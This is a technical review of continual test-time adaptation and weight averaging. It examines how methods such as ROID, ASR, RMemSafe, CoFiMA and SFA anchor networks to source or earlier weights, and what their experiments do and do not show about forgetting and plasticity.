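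A quick first check would be to score each of Lim and colleagues' runs on only its first 50,000 and first 200,000 images. If plain ROID matches or beats the reset methods on those images and falls behind later, stream length explains much of the disagreement. If ASR is already ahead, the settings or the data are the more likely cause. Separating the effect of the settings from that of the data would require running both groups' code on identical full-length streams, recording the time of every reset, and using enough starting points to average out the differences between excerpts.

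## What happens when the source network is itself wrong about the new data?

Source averaging, penalties and resets all pull a network back towards its source weights, so they depend on the source being worth returning to. That looks doubtful on CCC's hard level, where a ResNet-50 that classifies 76% of clean ImageNet photographs correctly gets only about 1.3% of images right. *Reliability-Gated Source Anchoring for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* introduces the term "blind anchoring" for pulling a network towards such a source as strongly as towards a good one. The paper proposes RMemSafe, an extension of ROID meant to prevent this.

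The harm from a wrong source network depends on what a method takes from it. A frozen teacher passes its predictions to the student as targets, so the student is trained on its mistakes. Source averaging uses only the source network's weights and never runs it on the new images, so wrong source predictions are a problem only if pulling the adapting network towards those weights also makes it worse.

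### The entropy gate

For each batch, RMemSafe runs the frozen source network and divides the entropy of its predictions by log C, the maximum for C classes. The result is the normalised entropy H, which is 0 for complete certainty and 1 when all classes are equally likely. The reliability of the source is then

R = max(0, 1 − H).

R multiplies a penalty for leaving the source weights:

2R(1 + 2H_a + D)‖θ − θ₀‖².

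Here H_a is the normalised entropy of the adapting network, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much the two networks' predictions differ. For a given R, the pull is stronger when the adapting network's predictions are uncertain or differ from the source's.

R also controls an agreement filter, which multiplies ROID's loss by

w = R(0.5 + 0.5s) + (1 − R),

where s is the cosine similarity between the two networks' class probabilities. With a fully reliable source, complete disagreement halves the loss. With R at 0, the filter does nothing.

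Three further additions do not depend on R. A loss term keeps the mix of predicted classes close to its running average, and the learning rate falls when the adapting network is uncertain. For the final prediction, RMemSafe averages the outputs for each image and its mirror image, giving the mirror image more weight when the network is uncertain.

RMemSafe proves a property called graceful decay. If the source network gives every class the same probability, then H = 1 and R = 0, so the penalty vanishes and w = 1. This leaves only ROID's own loss and the class-mix term, neither of which depends on the source.

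The proof substitutes directly into the formulas and concerns only the loss. It does not show that accuracy declines gracefully, or that the network stays stable once the penalty has gone. It also does not cover resets, which still restore the source weights, or a source that is confidently wrong.

### How much weaker is the pull?

On one hard CCC stream with a ResNet-50, H averaged about 0.74, equivalent to spreading probability evenly over 166 of the 1,000 classes. R stayed between 0.18 and 0.37, with a mean of 0.26, so the source never came close to the uniform predictions that the proof assumes.

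The RMemSafe paper describes this as a 3.8-fold reduction in the pull, since 1/0.26 is about 3.8, but that figure leaves out the bracketed term in the penalty. The published trace implies that D was about 0.4, so the bracketed term was at least 1.4 and the reduction at most 2.8-fold. If the adapting network's normalised entropy had been 0.5, the reduction would have been only 1.6-fold.

It is also unclear whether the gate weakens ROID's own pull. The RMemSafe paper describes that pull as an L2 penalty, while Marsden and colleagues define it as weight averaging. RMemSafe's settings include source averaging at 0.99, inherited from ROID, but its published algorithm has no averaging step. If the averaging is still active, the gate controls only an extra penalty. The averaging is roughly equivalent to a penalty of 2‖θ − θ₀‖², so the combined pull on the hard stream would then be at least a third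 stronger than in plain ROID.

ROID also lacks the agreement filter. Its cosine weighting compares each prediction with the adapting network's recent predictions, not with the source network's. The gate may therefore mainly restrain parts that RMemSafe adds.

### Where RMemSafe's improvement comes from

With a ResNet-50, adding RMemSafe to ROID with ASR's resets lowered the mean error over the three CCC levels by 1.05 points. In the ablation, each row adds one part to those above it, and the figures are accuracies in per cent.

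| Version | Easy | Medium | Hard | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROID + ASR | 53.54 | 47.20 | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + gated penalty | 53.55 | 47.21 | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + class-mix term | 53.55 | 47.21 | 15.44 | 38.73 |
| + gated agreement filter | 53.59 | 47.25 | 15.46 | 38.77 |
| + variable learning rate | 53.69 | 47.39 | 15.55 | 38.88 |
| + mirror images | 54.73 | 48.38 | 16.19 | 39.77 |

The two gated parts account for about 0.04 points of the gain and the mirror images for 0.89. Mirror images change only the final prediction, and ROID with ASR could use them just as easily. The total gain was also smallest on the hard level, where the source is worst and a gate should be most useful.

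Without resets, RMemSafe did slightly worse than plain ROID on seven of nine benchmarks, even though it had the advantage of mirror images. On the hard level with a ResNet-50, for example, its accuracy was 13.4%, compared with ROID's 13.9%.

The RMemSafe researchers also varied the strength of the penalty 16-fold on the hard level, which changed the error by at most 0.21 points. They attribute this to the low value of R, but multiplying every strength by 0.26 still leaves a 16-fold range. A simpler explanation is that the extra penalty has little effect, perhaps because ROID's averaging already limits how far the network moves.

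### Confident but wrong

A prediction can have low entropy and still be wrong. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Not Every Correction Helps* that confidence and entropy reflect only a network's certainty about the current image. The same prediction may deserve more or less trust depending on what other recent images look like.

Their method, GAIN, keeps the network frozen and corrects its predictions instead. It estimates where each class's internal features lie in the recent data, and from this derives an alternative prediction q. The final prediction for class k is proportional to

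s_k^(1−λ) q_k^λ,

where s is the source's prediction and λ runs from 0 (keep the source) to 1 (replace it). To choose λ for each image, GAIN uses a more cautious estimate that allows for uncertainty about the class centres, and picks the mixture that this estimate favours. Zhang and colleagues report 61.9% accuracy on ImageNet-C. The cautious estimate uses the same unlabelled history as q, however, so errors in that history can affect both. GAIN also changes no weights, so it offers an alternative to anchoring, not a way to decide how strong an anchor should be.

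One test of RMemSafe simulates a confidently wrong source by shuffling the source's 1,000 class labels with a fixed permutation. If the source originally gave "cat" a high probability for an image, it might now give "bus" that same probability. Shuffling leaves the entropy of its predictions unchanged, so the gate cannot detect it.

RMemSafe and ROID, both with ASR, were compared on three streams at each CCC level. With a ResNet-50, RMemSafe's mean error was only 0.17 points lower than ROID's, so most of its usual advantage disappeared. With a ViT, RMemSafe's mean error was 1.14 points higher than ROID's, and the gap was largest (2.01 points) at the medium level. There were too few streams to test the individual differences reliably.

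The shuffling changed only the source's predictions, so the penalty still pulled the network towards the original weights. RMemSafe probably did worse with the ViT because the apparent disagreement reduced the loss and strengthened the pull, so the network adapted too little. The experiment shows a danger in relying on source predictions, but it doesn't test whether bad source weights make a bad anchor.

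### Damaging the source weights

A second experiment, from the RMemSafe paper, did damage the weights. It added random noise to a network trained on CIFAR-10 until its accuracy on clean images fell to about 75%, 31% or 10%. With ten classes, 10% is no better than chance. Each damaged network then served as the source for 20 passes through CIFAR10-C. The table gives the mean error in per cent over three runs. Both methods include ASR's resets.

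| Source accuracy on clean images | ROID, random order | RMemSafe, random order | ROID, class-correlated | RMemSafe, class-correlated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 17.85 | 17.09 | 77.43 | 77.72 |
| 31% | 19.93 | 18.81 | 79.47 | 79.06 |
| 10% | 27.32 | 25.80 | 84.23 | 83.41 |

The researchers summarise the results with a harm slope, which is the rise in error from the best source to the worst, divided by the difference between the two sources' target accuracies (0.75 and 0.12). Averaged over both orders, the slope was 12.92 for ROID and 11.43 for RMemSafe. ROID's error was therefore 8.1 points higher with the worst source than with the best, and RMemSafe's was 7.2 points higher.

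The difference is in the direction the gate should produce, but the experiment compares complete methods and has no run with the gate turned off. R also fell only slightly as the source got worse, from 0.90 to 0.82 in random order and from 0.77 to 0.74 in class-correlated order, which could hardly have weakened the pull much.

The RMemSafe paper also divides the harm into a part that the gate reduces and a part that it doesn't. It solves for both parts from the two measured slopes, then uses them to "predict" RMemSafe's slope. The prediction matches because RMemSafe's measured slope was one of the inputs, so the match is not further evidence for the gate.

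R mostly tracked the order of the images. It perfectly separated the nine successful RMemSafe runs from the nine failures, but the successes were also the nine runs with images in random order. Its rank correlation with the source's clean accuracy was only 0.47. A frozen network with stored normalisation statistics would give an image the same prediction in any order. R's dependence on order therefore suggests that the source copy used by the gate recomputes its statistics for every batch, and that R partly reflected class-correlated batches.

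The worst source in the table was at chance on clean images, but its weights were still a workable starting point. ROID with ASR classified 72.7% of the corrupted images correctly in random order, even though it kept returning to that source throughout. The noise had changed the source's weights but not its stored means and deviations, so the two no longer matched. Recomputing the statistics removes much of this mismatch before adaptation changes any weights.

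### Can a source with poor predictions be a good anchor?

The same is true, to a lesser degree, of the undamaged ResNet-50 on CCC's hard level. Recomputing its statistics raised accuracy from 1.5% to 6.8% without changing its weights. The starting accuracy was low partly because Press and colleagues used this network's accuracy to set CCC's difficulty.

Networks can improve much further while staying tied to the source weights. In tests by Lim and colleagues, the same ResNet-50 reached 12.5% accuracy with ROID and 22.2% with ROID and ASR. Recomputed batch statistics can't explain all of the improvement, because ROID with ASR also nearly doubled the accuracy of a ViT, which has no batch statistics.

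In the earlier quadratic model of the loss, a source with a high loss can be a better anchor than one with a low loss. If h is the curvature and d* is the best displacement from the source, the loss at the source is ½h(d*)². With ROID's settings (λ of about 4), the network settles at a displacement of hd*/(h + 4).

If d* is 1 and h is 400, the source has a loss of 200, but the network moves 99% of the way to the minimum and ends with a loss of 0.02. If h is 4, the source's loss is only 2, but the network moves halfway and keeps a loss of 0.5. A bad source therefore does little harm if a small change in the weights sharply reduces the loss. It becomes a problem if good weights are far away in a direction where the loss changes slowly. This assumes that the loss used for adaptation favours correct predictions, which is not guaranteed without labels.

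Comparisons between methods also suggest that the source weights remain useful on the hard streams. In tests by Press and colleagues, EATA was far more accurate than ETA because it pulls the network towards the source weights, though this barely helped in the rerun by Lim and colleagues. CMF's moving anchor did much worse than ROID's fixed one, but it should have helped if the source weights were the main problem.

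Wang, Li and colleagues directly observed that a network's current accuracy can differ from how good a starting point it is for further adaptation. When they reset a network running EATA to its source weights, its accuracy dropped sharply, but after adapting to enough new images it did better than a network they had never reset.

The best evidence that resets towards a poor source do harm comes from RMemSafe with a ViT. Suppressing its resets at low values of R improved it to about the level of plain ROID on short hard streams. But plain ROID averages its weights with the same source after every batch, so the result is stronger evidence against those particular resets than against the source weights.

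Wrong source predictions do more damage when the source acts as a teacher. Sójka and colleagues compared frozen teachers with the same weights but either stored or updated normalisation statistics. The teacher's predictions were worse with stored statistics, which lowered the student's accuracy on 20 passes through ImageNet-C from 40.4% to 24.8% for AdaContrast, from 35.4% to 17.6% for CoTTA and from 32.9% to 16.2% for RoTTA. The CoTTA and RoTTA students were then less accurate than the unadapted network, which scored 18.0%.

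Even so, a frozen teacher did not make methods more sensitive to a damaged source. Sójka and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to the source weights and compared frozen teachers with EMA teachers. Accuracy usually fell as the noise increased. In some cases, such as AdaContrast on CIFAR10-C, it fell similarly with both teachers. In others, including CoTTA and PETAL on CIFAR10-C and DomainNet-126, the frozen teacher was more robust. Both teachers start from the same damaged weights, but only the EMA teacher can then absorb the student's errors.

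None of these experiments varies only the strength of source averaging on the hard streams. Running ROID on those streams with several values of α, keeping everything else unchanged, would test the objection. As α approaches 1 and the pull toward the source weights disappears, accuracy should rise if blind anchoring is the main problem and fall if the source weights are still useful.

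## Does averaging also work when the updates use labelled data?

The owner of a deployed network often updates it in stages, fine-tuning it on labelled data collected for each new task. Correct labels stop errors from accumulating, because a wrong prediction raises the loss instead of becoming the next target. Forgetting remains a problem because each stage trains the network on a narrow set of data.

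Training in stages also has a different aim. In test-time adaptation, a network mainly has to perform well in current conditions, so forgetting what it learned in fog does no harm if the fog never returns. A network trained in stages has to keep its original ability and every task it has learned since. The source weights contain none of the later tasks, so most methods use the previous average as the anchor and deliberately let it move.

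### How much of the original network remains

Suppose that stage t starts from the previous average θ̄_{t−1}, and that training then produces the weights θ_t. The new average takes a share s of these weights:

θ̄_t = (1 − s)θ̄_{t−1} + sθ_t, with θ̄₀ = θ₀.

Each stage multiplies the original network's share by 1 − s, so after T stages it is (1 − s)ᵀ. After ten stages, the share is 0.1% if s = 0.5 and 35% if s = 0.1.

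As with the EMA teacher, this explicit share understates the influence of the original weights. If training changes the weights by u_t in stage t, then θ_t = θ̄_{t−1} + u_t, and the average after T stages is

θ̄_T = θ₀ + s(u₁ + u₂ + … + u_T).

When the anchor moves, the average keeps the same share of every stage's change, whereas older changes would fade with a fixed source anchor, as they do in source averaging. For example, with s = 0.5 and ten stages, averaging keeps half of the first stage's change if the anchor moves, but only 0.1% if it is fixed. Later training can still reverse an earlier change, even with a moving anchor.

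### Continual Model Averaging

*Weighted Ensemble Models Are Strong Continual Learners* (Marouf, Roy and colleagues, 2023) introduces Continual Model Averaging (CoMA), a method based on the moving-anchor rule. CoMA starts averaging only after the second stage, so the first-stage weights replace θ₀ in the formula. With the default s of 0.4, the explicit share of the first-stage weights after ten stages is 0.6⁹, or about 1%.

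CoMA gives every weight in the network the same s. A second version, CoFiMA, gives more say to whichever stage a weight matters to most. It measures the importance F_{t,i} of weight i after stage t with the same kind of Fisher estimate as EATA, but uses that stage's training images and draws the labels from the network's own predicted probabilities. The new average for that weight is

θ̄_{t,i} = [sF_{t,i}θ_{t,i} + (1 − s)F_{t−1,i}θ̄_{t−1,i}] / [sF_{t,i} + (1 − s)F_{t−1,i}].

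If s is 0.4 and a weight is three times as important to the new task as to the previous one, the new value makes up 67% of the average. If the weight is three times as important to the previous task, the new value makes up 18%. But CoFiMA estimates the old importance only on data from the previous stage, so a weight that matters to the first task but not to the ninth gets little protection when the model learns the tenth.

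Marouf and colleagues tested both methods with a ViT-B/16 on four datasets: CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R, 200 species of birds and 196 models of car. They split each dataset into ten stages with different classes. At the end, the network had to choose among all the classes without knowing which stage an image came from. These are the final accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | Birds | Cars | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-R |
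|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential fine-tuning | 68.1 | 49.7 | 88.9 | 71.8 |
| SLCA (no averaging) | 84.7 | 67.7 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Equal average, every stage starts from θ₀ | 82.5 | 36.2 | 61.7 | 44.9 |
| Equal average, stages start from the last average | 84.3 | 71.8 | 91.7 | 75.9 |
| CoMA | 86.0 | 73.4 | 92.0 | 77.5 |
| CoFiMA | 87.1 | 77.0 | 92.8 | 78.3 |
| Training on all classes at once | 88.0 | 80.3 | 93.2 | 79.6 |

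SLCA uses a low learning rate for the pre-trained layers and retrains the final classifier with stored statistics about each class. CoMA uses the same method and adds averaging, so the difference between their results measures fairly directly what averaging contributes. Across the four datasets, SLCA improved on sequential fine-tuning by 10.6 points on average, CoMA added 2.0 points, and Fisher weighting added another 1.6. Most of the gain from averaging came from the cars dataset.

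The starting point of each stage mattered much more than the exact shares in the average. An equal average scored at least 30 points lower on three of the four datasets when every stage started from the original network than when each stage started from the last average. Evidently, networks trained separately on different classes do not combine well, even when they start from the same pre-trained network.

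Marouf and colleagues also tried a fixed source anchor on CIFAR-100, and CoFiMA did better over a range of values of s. They attribute this to the distance between the fine-tuned and original weights. Another possible explanation is that older changes fade, since at s = 0.3 a fixed anchor leaves less than 0.001% of the first stage's change after ten stages. But CoFiMA also used Fisher weighting, so the test does not isolate the anchor's effect.

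CoFiMA depends on pre-training. On CIFAR-100, a ResNet-18 trained with CoFiMA from random weights reached only 37.2% accuracy, compared with 69.1% when trained on all classes at once. With pre-training, the figures were 68.3% and 76.1%. This fits the evidence that networks need shared training to be linearly connected, although learning in stages from scratch might have gone badly even without averaging.

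### Patching a network

A simpler use of averaging is to repair one weakness. Ilharco, Wortsman and colleagues (2022), in *Patching open-vocabulary models by interpolating weights*, extended WiSE-FT to tasks with different classes from those the network already handled well. They fine-tuned CLIP on a new task and averaged the new weights with the original ones, choosing the proportions using held-out labelled images from both the new task and ImageNet. They applied this separately to nine tasks that CLIP did badly on, including traffic signs, satellite images and handwritten digits. With a ViT-L/14, accuracy rose by 15 to 60 points on the new tasks and fell by less than one point on ImageNet.

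They also patched a smaller network, a ViT-B/32, on all nine tasks in sequence. For each task, they fine-tuned the latest patched network and averaged the result with the network they had started from. Averaging raised the mean of ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the nine tasks by 11 points, whereas plain sequential fine-tuning lowered it by 4.6. However, they chose how much weight to give each fine-tuned network using validation images from all the tasks so far, so the method still needed some old labelled data.

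For a single task, stopping training early, lowering the learning rate or penalising distance from the original weights gave much the same trade-offs as averaging. The advantage of averaging was that s can be changed without another training run.

Averaging did not always beat mixing the original training objective into fine-tuning, which is a form of replay. For a network pre-trained on 400 million image–caption pairs, averaging did as well or better. However, the original objective needs very large batches, which the researchers could not reproduce, and continuing to train on it with smaller batches lowered ImageNet accuracy even without a new task. For a network pre-trained on 15 million pairs with small batches, mixing the objectives beat averaging.

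### Merging over many stages

In *How to Merge Your Multimodal Models Over Time?*, Udandarao, Roth and colleagues (2024) compared ways of merging models over longer sequences of tasks. They divided 41 datasets into 20 tasks, trained a CLIP network with 150 million parameters on each task in turn, and used 22 other datasets to measure how much general ability it kept. The overall score is the geometric mean of the percentage accuracies on the two groups of datasets.

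Fine-tuning the original network separately on each task and merging the results scored 54.6 at best. The choice among merging techniques, several of which pick or rescale individual weights, made little difference. Adding replay of earlier tasks raised the score to 58.2, and giving recent networks more weight raised it to 58.9. The simpler method of training sequentially with replay scored higher than all of these, at 59.1.

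The researchers then tested eight combinations of starting weights for each stage and weights to deploy. The best combination used a running average for both, which is CoMA's rule. Its advantage over sequential training grew as network size increased from 62 million to 1.37 billion parameters. At the larger sizes, it learned the new tasks about as well as sequential training and kept more general ability. The researchers also allowed unrestricted use of 2 million general image–caption pairs, so these experiments do not show that averaging removes the need for old data.

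The result for 100 tasks is uncertain. The running average ranks first in the main text but third in the appendix, because it kept too little general ability. Udandarao and colleagues reused the share s chosen for 20 tasks, and they note that it may not suit longer sequences. A possible reason is that, under the formula for a moving anchor, the average adds a share s of the change from every stage, and 100 tasks have five times as many stages as 20.

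### Averaging a language model with its base

Fine-tuning a language model on one skill can weaken others, and averaging its weights with the base model's is a remedy that takes little compute. *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) reports less forgetting when Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters were averaged with their pre-trained versions after training on a sequence of instruction tasks.

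Averaging can greatly reduce performance on the new task. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, for mathematics. Averaging with the base model left the commonsense score 0.04 points above the base model's, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, was 9.9 points lower than with ordinary fine-tuning. Giving easy training examples more weight lowered the GSM8K score by only 1.4 points and left the commonsense score 0.2 points below the base model's.

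### Averaging along the training path

If the weights are averaged only once, at the end of training, the network cannot recover the performance it loses on the new task. *Forget About It* (Kleiman, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2025) therefore averages during training. Its method, SFA, usually mixes in the weights from the start of the current task four times, at equal intervals, and continues training after each of the first three. This is source averaging with larger, less frequent steps and an anchor that changes only between tasks.

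They measure its strength as the fraction of an existing displacement that the four averages would remove without training in between. At a strength of 0.5, each average mixes in 16% of the anchor, so the four together leave 0.84⁴, or about half, of the displacement.

In the main test, Qwen3, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters, had already trained on mathematics and then trained on three legal classification tasks. Replay added maths problems from a store of 500, as a percentage of the input text. These are mean accuracies over three runs, in per cent:

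| Method | GSM8K | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Before legal training | 74.78 | 35.15 |
| Sequential fine-tuning | 67.07 | 91.30 |
| Sequential, half the learning rate | 70.91 | 90.18 |
| One equal average at the end | 72.25 | 88.47 |
| SFA, strength 0.5 | 72.25 | 90.43 |
| SFA, strength 0.75 | 73.04 | 88.05 |
| SFA, strength 0.9 | 74.37 | 80.98 |
| SFA, strength 0.99 | 74.96 | 54.96 |
| Replay, 1% | 74.50 | 89.74 |
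| Replay, 10% | 75.76 | 88.76 |

Averaging during training retained as much mathematics as averaging once at the end, and scored 2 points higher on law. Increasing the strength from 0.5 to 0.9 recovered 2.1 points on mathematics but lost 9.5 points on law.

Replay with 1% of old data did better on both subjects than SFA at a strength of 0.75 or 0.9. The 500 stored problems take up about half a megabyte, while SFA's copy of the weights takes 6.9 gigabytes. However, the 1% figure understates replay's influence. The legal answers are short, so the maths solutions made up about 11% of the text that the model learned to produce. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) also found that replaying pre-training data greatly reduced forgetting in both base and instruction-tuned models.

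Halving the learning rate recovered much of the lost mathematics performance without any averaging. Over five runs, SFA's lead over this baseline was 0.65 points in mathematics and 0.11 in law, both smaller than the variation between runs. A second experiment, with four text-classification tasks in sequence, gave a similar result. SFA beat sequential fine-tuning by 10.3 points at the same learning rate, but by only 1.1 points (standard deviation 1.8) when each method used its own best rate.

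### Larger models and the choice of anchor

Kleiman and colleagues also ran the four classification tasks with larger versions of Qwen3, using LoRA, which freezes the model and trains a small set of added weights. At 14 billion parameters, final accuracy was 79.9% for SFA, 78.6% for replay and 78.9% for AIMMerging, which combines replay with repeated averaging. At 1.7 billion, AIMMerging was 2.7 points better than SFA. Replay used only 20 stored examples per earlier task, a much smaller store than in the maths test.

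The order of the tasks also mattered. When the researchers swapped two tasks for the 14-billion-parameter model, SFA again scored 79.9%, but replay reached 79.6% and plain sequential fine-tuning 79.0%. SFA's one-point lead in the original order is therefore weak evidence that averaging overtakes replay in large models.

LoRA stores each change as the product of two matrices, and SFA averages the two matrices separately. As in the a·b·x network, this differs from averaging the products. At the three points that Kleiman and colleagues checked, averaging the matrices separately gave losses at least as low as averaging the products.

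They also compared SFA with Lookahead, an older optimisation method that moves its anchor after every average. With strengths chosen on held-out data, Lookahead reached 80.7% at 14 billion parameters and SFA reached 79.9%. But the chosen settings differed in more than the anchor. If every quarter of a task changed the weights equally, SFA would end 2.6 times as far from its starting point as Lookahead, so Lookahead may have scored higher just because it restrained the model more.

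In a separate test, a 14-billion-parameter model learned two more tasks after training on product reviews. SFA either updated the anchor between those two tasks or kept using the weights from the end of the review task. Keeping the old anchor gave a score 3.3 points higher on reviews but 1.8 points lower on the next task. The researchers chose a different strength for each version, so the anchor may not explain the whole difference.

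### Which findings carry over from unlabelled adaptation

Averaging involves almost the same trade-off when the updates use labelled data. In the legal tests, as in the sweep of α, a stronger pull toward the earlier weights protected old abilities but limited new learning. This fits the earlier tests by Marsden and colleagues with correct labels.

CMF's moving anchor can absorb errors, but this danger is mostly absent when the labels are correct, because the weights entering the anchor have at least learned their own task. A moving anchor is therefore the natural choice when later tasks are worth keeping. Labels also make the share s easier to choose, because the owner can measure learning and forgetting on held-out examples.

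In Kleiman's labelled classification tests, a better learning rate removed about nine tenths of the apparent gain, which makes the missing comparison between source averaging and a lower learning rate more important. A lower rate may not remove as much of the gain without labels, because it only slows a steady drift towards collapse, whereas source averaging limits how far the drift goes. The comparison would therefore need very long streams.

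## Can steady accuracy hide a loss of the ability to adapt?

On a very long stream, a successful run of source averaging produces a flat accuracy curve, but a network that learns nothing can produce one too. A ResNet-50 with frozen weights and only its normalisation statistics recomputed scores about 28% on CCC's medium streams, and its accuracy should stay roughly constant because the difficulty does. A flat curve rules out collapse, but it doesn't show whether the network could still learn from a new condition.

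### Three meanings of adaptability

Papers on adaptation use "adaptability" or "plasticity" for three different quantities:

- Stream accuracy is the share of current images that the network classifies correctly.
- Gain over the source is the stream accuracy minus the accuracy of the unadapted network on the same images.
- Trainability is how much the present weights would improve after a fixed number of good updates.

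Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, give trainability an exact form. Let L be the loss on a new task, θ the present weights and θ_k the weights after k gradient steps on that task's labelled data. Trainability is then

[L(θ) − E L(θ_k)] / L(θ),

where E is the average over random batches. A value of 0.6 means that k steps remove 60% of the loss. Dividing by the starting loss matters because a network that already does well on the task has little left to gain in absolute terms.

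### Accuracy as a measure of plasticity

Wang, Li and colleagues, who proposed shrink-restore, describe plasticity as the ability to keep learning from new data, but measure it by accuracy on the stream. In research on labelled data, *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy, 2023) uses a similar measure, averaging a network's accuracy over each task while it learns that task. A fall from task to task counts as a loss of plasticity only if the tasks are equally hard. CCC was built to keep difficulty constant, so a fall in accuracy there means that the network has become worse.

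Steady accuracy doesn't necessarily mean steady plasticity. One of Kumar's tests has 500 tasks, each of which shuffles the pixels of 10,000 handwritten digits in a new order. Knowledge from earlier tasks is of little use, so a network can score well only by learning quickly. On CCC, by contrast, the classes never change and the corruptions come from a fixed set, so a network could keep its accuracy by relying on what it learned in the first thousand batches.

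Falling accuracy is also ambiguous when a network adapts without labels. Kumar's networks train on correct labels, while a network running TENT trains on its own predictions, so its accuracy may fall because the targets are bad. Wang, Li and colleagues take collapse as a sign that the network can no longer learn new information, but they did not test whether a collapsed network would recover quickly if given correct labels.

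Their comparison of EATA with and without resets is more informative, because the network with resets overtook the one without and its lead grew as the stream went on. Both networks saw the same images and used the same update rule, so the older weights had become a worse starting point for EATA's updates. It is still unclear whether they had also become a worse starting point for learning from correct labels.

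### Does staying near the source preserve trainability?

There is a simple argument that it should. Let g(θ) be the gradient of the labelled loss on a new domain, and suppose that this gradient changes by at most K for each unit of distance in weight space. Then

‖g(θ)‖ ≥ ‖g(θ₀)‖ − K‖θ − θ₀‖.

If the source network has a large gradient on the new domain, any network close enough to it must also have a nonzero gradient, so a small gradient descent step lowers the loss. Source averaging caps the distance between the two networks. Without it, the distance can grow until the right side of the bound is negative and the bound guarantees nothing. But K is unknown for these networks, and the bound may guarantee nothing even at the capped distance.

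The quadratic model of the loss, ½h(d − d*)², leads to a similar conclusion. Each gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by 1 − ηh, so k steps remove a share 1 − (1 − ηh)²ᵏ of the loss wherever the network starts. If the loss were exactly quadratic, the network could therefore never lose trainability. To lose it, the network must move to a region where the loss has a different shape, for example because hidden units have stopped responding. An anchor makes such a move less likely.

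The same anchor keeps the network from using all of its trainability, because it stops the weights short of the minimum and erases older changes. After a few hundred batches of fog, more fog brings little improvement. Releasing the anchor might show that the weights could still learn a great deal, but that doesn't help the owner of the deployed network while the anchor is in place.

### Three explanations for a flat curve

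Steady accuracy can mean that adaptation has succeeded. ROID averages about 40% accuracy on CCC's medium streams, about 12 points more than recomputed statistics alone. Its prior correction may account for part of that gain, but ROID would be unlikely to do so well if the network's weights had learned nothing.

The accuracy curve can also be flat because training has achieved almost nothing, as with the frozen teachers tested by Sójka and colleagues. On 20 passes through ImageNet-R, three of the four methods beat the source network by more than three points, but so did recomputing the statistics without any training. CoTTA did 11 points better with an EMA teacher than with a frozen one, so there was much more to learn.

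When Sójka and colleagues used test labels to choose the learning rates, the students beat their frozen teachers in every case, so the students had probably not lost trainability. The default rates and the fixed targets had apparently held them back. The accuracies also don't show how far the weights moved, because weights can change a lot without improving the predictions.

The third explanation is that the updates are harmful and the averaging keeps undoing them. In ROID's ablation on class-correlated ImageNet-C, the network collapsed without source averaging, but with source averaging it was more accurate than the unadapted network. The averaged network had therefore kept something useful from the updates, but its accuracy depended on constant correction, which a steady accuracy curve would not show.

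### Gains over repeated visits

A stream that returns to earlier conditions shows whether a network builds on what it has learned. Lim and colleagues repeated a cycle of four corruptions (Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise and contrast) 20 times. Each cycle had 5,000 images of each corruption and took about 313 batches. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 in per cent. Recovery is the penalty that pulls ASR's network towards averages of its earlier adapted weights.

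| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 15 | Visit 20 | Mean of all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source network | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| ETA | 30.6 | 36.8 | 36.2 | 36.0 | 35.8 | 35.9 |
| ROID | 35.3 | 38.0 | 38.1 | 38.2 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| ROID + ASR, no recovery | 35.4 | – | 41.6 | 41.6 | 41.2 | 41.0 |
| ROID + ASR | 35.7 | 41.0 | 42.2 | 42.1 | 43.0 | 41.6 |

ROID stops improving by the fifth visit, as expected from its averaging rule. With α = 0.99, only 4% of a displacement in the weights remains after one visit and 0.2% after two. The network therefore soon follows nearly the same path through weight space on every visit, and its trainability on visit 20 should be close to what it was on visit 5. Because the gradients depend on the current weights, the network could still get stuck in a bad state that sustains itself, but ROID's steady accuracy shows no sign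 of this.

The plateau at 38% can't be due only to the anchor limiting how far the network can move. CMF's moving anchor raised the mean to 39.4%, which suggests that a fixed anchor lowers accuracy somewhat. But ASR without recovery raised the mean to 41.0%, although its resets pull part of the network even closer to the source. The resets may have removed damage that averaging had left in the last layers. Adding recovery raised the mean by another 0.6 points and the accuracy on the last visit by 1.8 points.

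These results don't isolate the effect of weight averaging, because ROID kept it in every version. The complete ASR method adds resets, recovery and settings that vary with the disagreement between the source and adapted networks. ETA doesn't average weights, but it also uses a different loss and has no prior correction. The test measures only accuracy under each method's own unlabelled updates, so it can't distinguish a loss of trainability in the weights from updates that are no longer useful.

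Running ROID with full resets every 1,000 batches comes closer to testing the weights themselves. It scored 35.6% on the first visit and 35.8% on the twentieth and last, but the sixth reset had returned the network to its source weights at about the start of that last visit. The similar scores therefore don't show that the network failed to build on experience. Its mean over all visits was 37.2%. In a variant of the test with irregular changes, accuracy dipped on visits 4, 7, 10, 13, 16 and 20, about where the resets fell.

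ROID without resets scored 38.0% on the last visit, 2.3 points more than the newly reset network on the same images. The adapted weights were therefore a better starting point for ROID's updates than the source weights. But the network without resets had already seen these images 19 times, so this result is weak evidence of how well it would learn a new corruption.

### Plasticity loss with correct labels

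Networks also lose plasticity when they train on correct labels, so wrong pseudo-labels are not the only cause. In 2024, Dohare and colleagues showed with variants of a handwritten-digit dataset that networks lose plasticity after long training on changing data, and that smaller networks lose it sooner.

*Vision Transformers that Never Stop Learning* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found the same in a ViT-B/16 that learned 200 tasks of five CIFAR-100 classes each. Its average accuracy was 14.9% below that of a network re-initialised before every task. Features lost variety fastest in the deeper blocks, which fits how ASR resets layers from the output end. Freezing the first 11 of the 12 blocks improved accuracy. Replacing little-used hidden units hardly helped, but an optimiser that regulates update size helped much more.

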